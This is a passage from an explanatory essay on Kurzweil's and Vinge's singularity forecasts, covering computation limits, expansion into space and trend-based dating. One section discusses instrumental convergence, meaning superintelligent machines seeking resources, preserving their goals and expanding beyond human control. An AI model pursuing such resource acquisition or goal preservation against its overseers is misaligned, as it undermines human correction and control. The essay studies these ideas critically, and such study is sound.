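A hot computer could do more. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that an object's energy limits how fast it can compute. The energy in a kilogram of matter is given by E = mc². Dividing it by Planck's constant and allowing for a small numerical factor gives a limit of about 5 × 10^50 cps. To reach that limit, the computer would have to convert its whole mass into energy without blowing apart. Kurzweil compares this to a thermonuclear explosion and says the computer would need careful packaging.

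Kurzweil expects real machines to end up between 10^42 and 10^50 cps per kilogram, very close to the upper limit, because a civilisation that had reached 10^42 would use its intelligence to work out how to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on. This assumes that physics allows a workable design at every step, since greater intelligence only makes such a design easier to find.

Kurzweil thinks engineers might eventually compute with structures much smaller than atoms, though he calls this speculative and does not rely on it. He includes an objection from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book laid the foundations of nanotechnology. Drexler says that, with the stable particles now known, structures that small would need the enormous pressure inside a collapsed star. He expects that even there the result would be a very dense, metal-like lump of little use as a machine.

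### Filling the solar system

The solar system weighs about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the sun. At 10^50 cps per kilogram, that allows roughly 10^80 cps. Kurzweil does not expect the civilisation to use all of this matter. One-twentieth of one percent of it would give 10^69 cps in cool computers or 10^77 in hot ones. He estimates the solar system's capacity at 10^70 to 10^80 cps.

One-twentieth of one percent of the solar system's mass is 10^27 kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter. By Kurzweil's figures, all the matter outside the sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, has about a sixth of that mass. The builders would therefore have to make computers out of hydrogen and helium or take material from the sun.

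The designs Kurzweil cites are also much less powerful than his theoretical limits allow. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg analysed a computer called Zeus, a body of diamond-like carbon weighing nearly twice as much as the Earth, and estimated its peak at 10^61 cps. That is about 10^36 cps per kilogram, a millionth of the cool limit. Converting the whole solar system, including the sun, into computers with the same capacity per kilogram would yield only about 10^66 cps. A second design, Uranos, consists of nested shells around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it, and has an estimated capacity of 10^51 cps. These designs show that some of the practical problems have been studied, but they do not support a figure of 10^70 or more. If they are a better guide than the theoretical limits, the solar system would reach its maximum computation at a lower level,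 and the pressure to leave would come sooner.

Kurzweil expects the Earth to survive all this. Builders could arrange the shells so that sunlight still reached it, and the whole biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would use very little of what is available to the civilisation. That doesn't give the civilisation a reason to preserve it, so he relies on his expectation that the new intelligence would have great respect for its biological heritage. He does not dismiss the survival claim altogether, since he concedes that the singularity will also increase people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

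Once the solar system is nearly full, Kurzweil writes, "we will have no choice but to expand outward". This is true only of a civilisation that insists on growing. In the Edge talk, he said it would want ever-greater horizons, "as is the nature of intelligence and evolution". Evolution favours organisms that spread, but intelligent beings sometimes stop. Answering critics who say exponential growth always ends, Kurzweil points out that population growth has largely stopped in the developed world because families choose to have fewer children. A civilisation able to redesign its own minds could also decide that it had enough computing power.

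### Nanobots instead of people

Some critics told Kurzweil that people and their equipment could not travel between the stars at close to the speed of light, because the acceleration would crush them or they would hit material in space. He replies that gradual acceleration would solve the first problem, and that both objections wrongly assume biological humans would make the trip. He expects almost all intelligence to be nonbiological by then, so sending humans would make no sense. The civilisation would send swarms of many trillions of self-replicating nanobots. Some would settle in another planetary system, where they could find carbon and the other elements they needed.

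The nanobots would not have to carry everything the civilisation knew. Once established, a colony could receive more information by transmission at the speed of light. Alternatively, the senders could divide the software among billions of nanobots. The first few to settle would multiply, catch the others as they passed, and put the pieces together. Kurzweil leaves the choice between these methods to future engineers.

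Each small probe takes little energy to launch, and a swarm can lose most of its members and still succeed. But at nearly the speed of light, every hydrogen atom would strike a nanobot like a particle of radiation, and a robot the size of a blood cell has no room for thick shielding. Stopping may be even harder. An established colony might be able to catch later arrivals, but the first nanobots would have to slow down without help, and Kurzweil does not say how.

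Kurzweil explains why a civilisation would send machines into space, but leaves open whether it would need the singularity to be able to do so. He expected nanobots to be in use in the 2020s, about two decades before his date for the singularity, so on his timetable people would have at least part of the technology before then. In his account, the singularity creates the demand for more matter for computation and makes human passengers unnecessary.

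### When the solar system would be full

Kurzweil says that computation will reach the limits of the solar system early in the twenty-second century. Whether it does depends on how much computing power there is in 2100, and his two figures for that differ by a factor of a billion. The *Epilogue* gives 10^60 cps for the whole civilisation of 2099. In the chapter on the cosmos, Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy that much by 2100, so a trillion dollars of spending would give a total of 10^69 cps.

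In the Edge talk, Kurzweil said that a growth rate of a thousandfold per decade, or about one doubling a year, was conservative. Applying this rate to the twenty-first century as well gives a third starting point. He estimates that a thousand dollars bought about 10^8 cps at the end of the twentieth century. At a thousandfold per decade, it would buy 10^38 cps by 2100, and a trillion dollars would buy 10^47.

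The table shows how long it would take to reach the limits of the solar system from each starting point if growth continued at a thousandfold per decade.

| Total computing power in 2100 | Years to reach 10^70 cps | Years to reach 10^80 cps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^69 cps | 3 | 37 |
| 10^60 cps | 33 | 67 |
| 10^47 cps | 77 | 110 |

Only the first row clearly fits "early in the twenty-second century", and it assumes a hundred years of accelerating growth. For a thousand dollars to go from buying 10^8 cps to buying 10^60 in a century, computing power must increase about 160,000-fold in an average decade. Kurzweil's early date therefore depends on double exponential growth continuing for the whole century. With steady growth, the solar system would fill up between about 2177 and 2210. That delay would not change the order of events, and it is tiny compared with the age of the universe. But his dates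 depend much more on the assumed acceleration than on his estimates of how much computation matter can support.

### Growth at the speed of light

Expansion into space would follow a different pattern of growth. If nanobots left a full solar system in every direction at almost the speed of light, after t years they would have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of that sphere, and roughly the amount of matter in it, grows as the cube of t.

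Before departure, computing power was doubling about once a year. To maintain that rate for the first ten years, the civilisation would need about a thousand solar systems' worth of matter, but only about a dozen stars lie within ten light-years of the sun. After 100 years, the next doubling takes 26 years, because a sphere doubles in volume when its radius grows by 26%. After 1,000 years, it takes 260 years. Growth slows further once the nanobots have reached the top and bottom of the galaxy's disc, since the remaining stars then lie mostly in a flat ring around them.

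If nothing can travel faster than light, accelerating returns in total computing power end when the expansion begins. The new computers would also be too far apart to work together as one fast machine. Getting an answer from a colony 100 light-years away would take 200 years, and each colony could do an immense amount of thinking on its own in that time.

Kurzweil accepts much of this. He says exponential growth "will hit a wall during the twenty-second century", and that filling the universe would take billions of years if the speed of light is a fixed barrier. Even then, the civilisation could fill only the part of the universe that light from Earth can reach. His law describes growth up to saturation and gives no reason to expect rapid growth afterwards.

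Kurzweil's much shorter timescales apply only if there is a way round the barrier. In the Edge talk, he suggested that intelligence could then saturate the whole universe within 300 years. He reasoned that computing capacity growing a thousandfold each decade would increase by a factor of 10^90 in that time, and that Lloyd had estimated the information content of the universe at about 10^90 bits. This calculation leaves out travel and assumes that the civilisation can reach new matter as quickly as its computers need it. Three years later, Kurzweil brought the date forward to well before the end of the twenty-second century, based on double exponential growth.

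The book also gives 10^90 cps as the most the universe could compute, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other figures. He puts the number of particles in the universe at about 10^80. If they were all hydrogen atoms, they would weigh about 10^53 kilograms, and at the hot limit of 10^50 cps per kilogram they could perform about 10^103 cps, ten trillion times the book's figure. If computation grew a thousandfold per decade, the higher limit would postpone saturation by only about 43 years, so the discrepancy has little effect on his overall account. It does suggest that readers should treat his largest numbers as rough illustrations.

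### Ways round the speed of light

Kurzweil explains that neither quantum entanglement nor the expansion of space can be used to send information faster than light. Measuring one of two entangled particles seems to settle the state of the other instantly, however far apart they are, but this transmits only random results, so it cannot carry a message. Distant galaxies move apart faster than light because the space between them is expanding, but this cannot be used to send information either. He hopes instead that wormholes or changes to the speed of light itself might make it possible.

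A wormhole is a tunnel through space-time that would be a shortcut between distant places. In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Uri Yurtsever described how an advanced civilisation might make one. It would enlarge a naturally occurring wormhole smaller than an atom, hold it open, and carry one end away on a fast ship. Kurzweil gives the example of a ship travelling to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. The voyage takes about 25 years by clocks on Earth but only three months by clocks on the ship. The two ends of the tunnel keep the same time, so people on Earth could step through to Vega after three months. Nanobots would need a tunnel only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide.

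General relativity allows such tunnels, but nobody has observed one. Holding one open would require negative energy, which physicists know only in minute amounts, and they have no idea how to collect enough of it. Because of the difference between the clocks, bringing the far end of the tunnel back to Earth would also turn it into a time machine, which many physicists take as a sign that such tunnels cannot exist.

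The evidence for a changing speed of light came from a natural nuclear reactor that operated in West Africa about two billion years ago. Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson of Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the isotopes it left behind. They calculated that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 100 million. The speed of light is one of the quantities that make up this constant, so light might have sped up over that time by about 13 metres per second, on top of nearly 300 million. Kurzweil said the result needed checking, and it has not held up well. Lamoreaux later took part in a new analysis of the reactor that was consistent with no change.

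Kurzweil argues that engineers often take a subtle effect and amplify it enormously, and that the right question is what a civilisation trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than ours could do. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that a task is impossible because humans find it too difficult. But if the speed of light is a fixed limit, greater intelligence will not let a civilisation exceed it. Kurzweil says he would bet on a way round it within a couple of hundred years, but he calls this speculation and says that none of his forecasts for the singularity depend on it. Without a way round it, the sixth epoch could still happen, but it would last for billions of years.

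### The 2024 book

Kurzweil returned to the six epochs in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still expects the singularity in 2045 and intelligence to spread through the universe in the sixth epoch. He now describes this as turning ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised to compute as densely as possible. The 2005 book has a long section on the destiny of the cosmos, but the later one is mainly about intelligence, personal identity, jobs, health and the dangers of new technology over the next few decades.

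## What can be predicted about a world of superhuman minds

Vinge and Kurzweil both expect superhuman minds within decades, but they disagree about most of what surrounds that event.

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The creation of superhuman minds, by any of several routes | The exponential growth of computing power, which leads people to merge with machines |
| Rupture or continuity | A rupture, after which the old rules of progress no longer apply | A smooth curve that looks like a rupture to people whose brains have not changed |
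| Who inherits the future | Superhuman minds, which may or may not keep humans around | A civilisation that is still human, though most of its thinking is nonbiological |
| What people can foresee | The run-up, but not the consequences | The outline of what follows, with dates and quantities |
| The place of space | A refuge for humans if no singularity happens; otherwise probably important in ways nobody can imagine | The next supply of matter and energy once the solar system is nearly full |

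### Three ideas with one name

People often conflate the two accounts. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributed this to three schools of thought using the same word, "singularity". He identified a core claim and a strong claim for each school.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

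Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon view. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything in human history. Its strong claim is that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future after it arrives is absolutely unpredictable.

The third school, which includes Yudkowsky, takes Good's intelligence explosion as its core claim. In the strong form of this claim, each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

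The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^60 cps for 2099 extends the growth of computing beyond the first superhuman minds. This contradicts the strong claims that the future is unpredictable and that progress will speed up far beyond the old curve.

Kurzweil's book makes the confusion easy. He opens the section that defines his singularity with long passages from Vinge and Good, including Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He later writes that once scientists are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress in today's terms. If computing power doubles every year, a century of progress is a hundred doublings, or about 10^30-fold growth. At the average rate his forecast for 2099 requires, that much growth would take nearly sixty years. The claim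 about an hour and the forecast for 2099 can both be true only if something slower than thought, such as building the hardware, limits progress.

Vinge does not fit neatly into one school either, because he also accepted Good's explosion. Yudkowsky's scheme sorts claims better than it sorts people.

### Kurzweil's answer to the horizon

Replying to his critics in 1998, Vinge said he liked the word "singularity" because in general relativity it suggests a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. In his account, the simple model that fails assumes that people make the inventions. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

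Kurzweil says he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the horizon. In the *Epilogue* he asks how brains limited to 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second (cps) could imagine what a civilisation with 10^60 cps will think and do. He answers with his black-hole comparison, and says he believes people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

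The statement Kurzweil considers most important is that our civilisation "will remain human". He even predicts that people who decline to enhance themselves will see its most powerful minds as devoted servants, who use a trivial part of their intellect to meet every human need.

Kurzweil's claim that the civilisation will remain human may be true by definition. He says that our understanding of the word "human" will move beyond its biological origins, and if the word comes to cover whatever descends from us, the claim will hold however the civilisation behaves. His claim about devoted servants is a real prediction, but it concerns motives, which Vinge thinks people are least able to foresee. Kurzweil bases it on his expectation that the new minds will start from human brains and human knowledge.

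A superhuman mind that grew out of a human one would keep some of its traits, but perhaps not the ones that would help us predict its aims. Vinge told Kelly that a person who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble the original about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. An adult has the same DNA as the zygote, but no one could work out the adult's ambitions from that DNA.

### The debate of 1998

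The fullest early test of the prediction claim was an online discussion that the economist Hanson organised and describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Hanson also invited Good, who did not comment. Two weeks of open argument followed in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits.

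Vinge remarked that the most frequent complaint this time was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to hearing instead that machines would never equal human minds.

Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, arguing that people, unlike goldfish, have passed a threshold of abstract thought, and that any mind past it should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable one, if slowly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a more recent philosophical paper, gives another reason to doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale. It defends a nonlinear model, on which a system can excel at one kind of task without having broad ability, and can make foolish errors despite having it. If superhuman minds are uneven in this way, we may find them opaque in some respects and quite easy to follow in others.

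Finney (1998) asked what insects can predict about people. A butterfly understands nothing, but its instincts contain a crude model of the world in which large animals are to be avoided. That model works well on humans, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about minds whose thoughts were far beyond them. The comparison is clever, but it overstates what insects can predict. Natural selection adapted butterflies to large animals over millions of years, and it left moths helpless around electric lamps. Humans have no similar history with superhuman minds to prepare them.

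Other critics pointed to limits that no mind can escape. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, gave the example that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists noticed this only in 1982, although it follows from laws they had known since the 1920s. They can therefore identify some limits of future technology without knowing anything about how it will work. Vinge accepted that some clear goals are out of reach even for superhuman minds. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the motion of large objects unpredictable surprisingly soon, however intelligent the predictor is. Such limits narrow the range of possible futures but don't determine what a mind will choose within that range.

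Economic constraints bear more directly on what superhuman minds would choose to do. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, expected that a superhuman mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that such minds would need ordinary people if they wanted physical power. Vinge disagreed with Benford because he expected the minds to have their own infrastructure soon. Vinge seems right in the long run. The delays More described matter most in the first years, and they are little help in predicting what a self-sufficient civilisation of machines would do a thousand years later.

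Selection, which Hanson emphasised, makes some long-run outcomes predictable. Suppose there are a thousand groups of superhuman minds with different aims, and only one likes to send copies of itself to other stars. If the copies inherit that preference and nobody interferes, that group's descendants will eventually hold most of the settled places. An observer could predict this without understanding any of the groups' aims.

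The philosopher Nick Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also objected on practical grounds to the claim that nothing beyond the singularity could be foreseen. If that were true, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

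Vinge retreated to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if progress continued, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with vast unconscious machinery supplying it with something like extraordinarily good intuition.

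Hanson replied that it was hard to object much to the milder wording, and that the real issue was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that it could happen within a few years. When Vinge answered with a list of scenarios, Hanson ended his side of the exchange with "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

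Hanson was right that little remained of the strict claim of unpredictability by then. Vinge did not return to it in a 2005 talk to programmers, where he called what follows a singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Even a much less knowable future could include Bostrom's expanding sphere.

### Predicting a result without the moves

The strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to the event horizon school relies on an analogy with chess. To know where a champion will move, you would have to play at the champion's level. This is true of individual moves, but weaker players watching the game can often predict that the champion will win.

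*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, explains how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In its example, a weak amateur tries to guess the next move in a game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. The amateur can only look for the best move, so his guess would be the same whichever player was about to move. But his belief that Kasparov is stronger gives him good reason to expect the game to end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

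The essay's other example is a lift to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict the driver's next turn, but is confident of arriving from knowing that the driver wants to get there, plans competently and is familiar with the city. *Vingean uncertainty* names the same idea after Vinge: as a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. IBM's programmers could not foresee the moves of their chess computer Deep Blue, but they knew it would try to win.

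Superior intelligence does not by itself make a mind unpredictable. It can even make the outcome easier to predict, since a good driver will probably reach her destination while a poor one might get lost. But the prediction depends on knowing the goal, which under the rules of chess is to win. A grandmaster who wanted to let a child win could lose just as reliably, and a spectator who knew only her strength would predict the wrong result.

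Bostrom tried to fill this gap in 1998. He argued that a superintelligence built without serious mistakes would have the values its creators gave it, so one could predict the world after the singularity by finding out what they value. He granted that a mistake could leave it with values nobody intended. His method also requires forecasting who will build the machine and what they will want. Without knowing the machine's values, one could predict expansion into space only if it followed from nearly every goal the machine might have.

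### More matter and energy for almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the main argument for such a result in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A machine needs matter, energy, space and time to pursue any goal, and having more of them nearly always lets it do better. Omohundro therefore expected advanced systems to seek resources unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it.

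Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed resources among several things useful for a very wide range of final goals, along with survival, stable goals, better thinking and better technology. The idea became known as instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means. Most resources are in space. The Earth, for example, receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Bostrom drew the same conclusion as in 1998 for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and expected self-replicating probes to carry its infrastructure outward in every direction.

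He also warned that such a mind's behaviour might remain hard to predict, because the mind could pursue these means in ways that would never occur to us. This is another case where the result can be predicted but not the steps that lead to it, so the argument does not conflict with Vinge's milder claim.

It does leave out a step. Let R be the resources a mind already has, r the resources it could gain by expanding, and V(R) how well it can achieve its goals with resources R. Let C be everything that expansion costs it, including risks, measured on the same scale as V. The mind has reason to expand only if

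V(R + r) − V(R) > C

Omohundro and Bostrom give good reasons to think the left side is above zero for almost any goal. But expansion requires it to be above C, so a mind could value extra resources a little and still not expand into space.

### Reasons to stay at home

A machine that wants to prove one theorem, or to keep one city safe and comfortable, may get nearly everything it wants from the resources of a single planet, so the left side of the inequality shrinks toward zero. Bostrom answered a version of this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources in order to check. This argument works if the machine cares about even the smallest increase in certainty. A machine satisfied with 99.9 percent certainty would stop, and so would one for which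 the risks of building a fleet of probes outweighed the tiny gain in certainty.

Impatience has a similar effect. If a mind values a benefit 1 percent less for each year it has to wait, then matter 1,000 light-years away, which it could not begin to use for at least 1,000 years, is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of the same matter at home. There is more matter farther out, because the volume of a thin shell of space grows as the square of its radius, but beyond about 200 light-years the discount outweighs this growth. A shell 2,000 light-years away is worth roughly a millionth as much as one at 200. Such a mind might still settle thousands of nearby stars if doing so took few resources, but it would have almost no reason to cross the galaxy.

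Coordination could also prevent expansion. Colonies light-years apart could not consult one another quickly and might become rivals, so a civilisation that foresaw this might keep everyone at home. The argument from selection would then fail, since it assumes that nobody can stop the one group that wants to leave. Preventing departures would be easiest at the beginning, while everyone capable of launching a probe lived in one solar system, but the ban would have to hold for as long as anyone wanted to go. Bostrom already suspected in 1998 that there might not be many independent agents after a singularity. If a single authority made the decision, expansion would depend on what that authority wanted rather than on selection.

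Finally, superhuman minds might prefer to be compact. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a signal's round trip to the Moon, which takes about two and a half seconds, would seem to take a month, and an exchange with the nearest star more than eight million years. The futurist John Smart has hypothesised that advanced civilisations turn inward. Vinge wondered in 1998 whether superintelligences might like the higher data rates possible on the surface of a neutron star.

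The delays are a strong reason to keep the parts of one mind close together, but a weaker reason to leave everything else alone. A compact mind could still use energy collected far away, or want outposts to guard against disaster. Vinge's example also weakens the objection, because the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light-years from the sun, and minds that wanted to live on one would first have to cross that distance.

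### Recent criticism

Since 2024, philosophers have examined whether resources and power are useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that such agents lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources.

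His result weakens the argument for expansion but does not refute it. An agent that keeps its options open has some reason to send out probes early, while it still can. But an agent that dislikes leaving things to chance may not want distant colonies whose behaviour it cannot control. And the desires of real machines will not be random, since people train them for particular purposes.

Christian Tarsney reached a more favourable conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that had already outgrown every rival on Earth would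 be such an agent, so his doubts apply less to the case that matters for settling space.

Another criticism, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), concerns the stability of goals. Proponents usually say that a rational agent will protect its goals because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. The three philosophers reply that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Whether or not they are right, goals would have to last a very long time to guide expansion across the galaxy. The crossing takes about a hundred thousand years even at the speed of light, and the probes that arrived would be distant copies of those that left. If their goals drifted, expansion might continue only where selection kept favouring the probes that travelled on.

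Conceptual argument is therefore enough to reject the strict prediction claim, because superior intelligence does not make every outcome unforeseeable. The usefulness of resources is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect some outcomes more than others. It also supports Kurzweil's account better than his own appeal to the nature of intelligence does, and it does not require the new minds to be human in any sense.

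The argument yields a conditional forecast. If at least one superhuman agent has goals that more resources would keep serving, if those goals last or selection replaces them with others that favour travel, and if nobody stops it, then it will expand wherever the gain exceeds the resources required. Reasoning about minds in general cannot establish that these conditions will hold or how many resources expansion would require, which depends on energy, distance and engineering.

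## What trend data and dated forecasts show about a threshold

Vinge and Kurzweil both predicted when superhuman minds would arrive, basing their dates largely on trends. Arguments about what such minds would want do not establish when they will arrive, or whether the change will be as sharp as the word "threshold" suggests. The dates matter for expansion into space because if machines surpass people within a few decades, they will do so before people could settle other stars, even if people could eventually have managed it alone.

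### Kurzweil's milestone charts

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts of major events, running from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as one continuous acceleration through biology and into technology.

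Critics suspected that Kurzweil had picked events to fit the line. He replied with fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The lists differ in their dates and in which events they treat as important, but together they form a thicker version of the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis merged overlapping events into 28 clusters, which also followed the line.

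The main criticism is that people list recent events more densely than distant ones, and that this habit alone produces such a line. Suppose someone lists one event for each power of ten: 10 billion years ago, 1 billion, 100 million, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps are 9 billion years, 900 million, 90 million and so on. On Kurzweil's axes they form a straight line, whatever the events were. Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that someone who made the same chart in an earlier century would have found the acceleration heading toward their own time.

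The agreement between the fifteen lists is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked his own favourites, but it does little to rule out a shared bias, because people of roughly the same period compiled all of them. The lists are also not fully independent, since two are Modis's own.

Modis himself became a critic, arguing in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows an S-curve, whose early part looks just like an exponential. In 2002 he had already fitted both curves to his milestones, and the data supported both. The exponential put the next milestone about 13 years after the last cluster, which fell in the 1990s, and the S-curve put it about 38 years after. If the S-curve was right, change was near its fastest and would soon slow down.

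The acceleration is at least partly real, not just an illusion of memory. For most of the Earth's history there were only microbes, and people have lived in cities for only a few thousand years. But the charts can't be used to date a singularity, because a line like the one in the invented example reaches a gap of zero at whatever moment the chart-maker calls the present.

Such a line also does not show the exponential growth that Kurzweil says it does. He estimates that the rate of major technical change now doubles every decade. If that had been true throughout the twentieth century, a change that took ten years in 2000 would have taken about ten thousand in 1900. Kurzweil avoids this result by adding that the acceleration is itself speeding up, but then the past gives no fixed rate to extend into the future. A constant ten-year doubling would produce about 15,000 years of progress, at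 the rate of 2000, in the twenty-first century, while Kurzweil's figure is 20,000. Neither number can be checked, because there is no unit for measuring progress.

### Growth that reaches infinity

The invented list follows a hyperbola, a curve that behaves very differently from an exponential. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size. In hyperbolic growth of the simplest kind, it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size:

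dx/dt = 0.01x²

If x starts at 1, the solution is

x = 1/(1 − 0.01t)

The table compares this with the exponential dx/dt = 0.01x, which starts at the same size and the same speed.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | No finite value |

The exponential doubles every 69 years forever. The hyperbola takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second, 12.5 the third, and half as long each time after that. The intervals add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. Any power above 1 gives a finite date, though with x^1.1 in place of x² the date would be a thousand years away instead of a hundred.

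Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic equation that fits the data well must still fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. The equation does not show whether the trend will end in a breakthrough, a slowdown or a collapse. Kurzweil's curves stay finite, so they have no date by which they must fail for this reason.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. They suggested that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite. People cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. They therefore made the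 growth rate per person rise with the population, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted k to these estimates and got 0.99, which makes the power almost exactly 2. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 percent on average. It predicted that the population would become infinite at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The researchers joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They also said Napoleon could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 30 years.

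Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The paper was partly an argument for birth control and called for families averaging just over two children. It mentioned space travel as a proposed alternative, and the only drawback it gave was that the travellers could not be permitted to return to Earth.

This table compares the fitted equation with the actual population at the start of each year, in billions.

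| Year | Equation | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the real population ran slightly ahead of the curve, then fell behind it in the 1990s. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots newer data against the original fit, also puts the break at around 2000. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

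The fit did not depend on the data available in 1960. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth at first, then faster growth, and a true hyperbola only from about 1700, with its singularity in 2030. A curve can therefore fit growth well for more than two centuries and still fail within a few decades of the singularity it predicts.

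Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains the failure through the feedback that had produced the curve. More people produced more inventions, and more inventions allowed the Earth to feed more people. In the 1960s the second link weakened because richer families did not have more children. In his view, this cancelled a singularity that had been on its way. He suggests that AI could revive it, because a society could then spend money on machines that do research instead of waiting for people to be born and educated.

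### World output

If inventions now produce wealth instead of people, total economic output may be a better measure to follow. David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. Von Foerster's team had fitted a smooth curve, but Roodman built chance into the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky invention at one date affects output at all later dates. For each date, the model gives a range of possible outputs at the next one, which let Roodman check how surprising the actual output was.

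The model fit closely, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predicted range. It also predicts that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take this prediction literally, since it contradicts both physics and two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model predicted a collapse instead. He concluded that the human system is unstable, not that output is certain to explode.

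His model depends on ancient figures that are mostly guesses. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate the population and assume an income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that these figures are too weak to distinguish one long acceleration from a few separate jumps.

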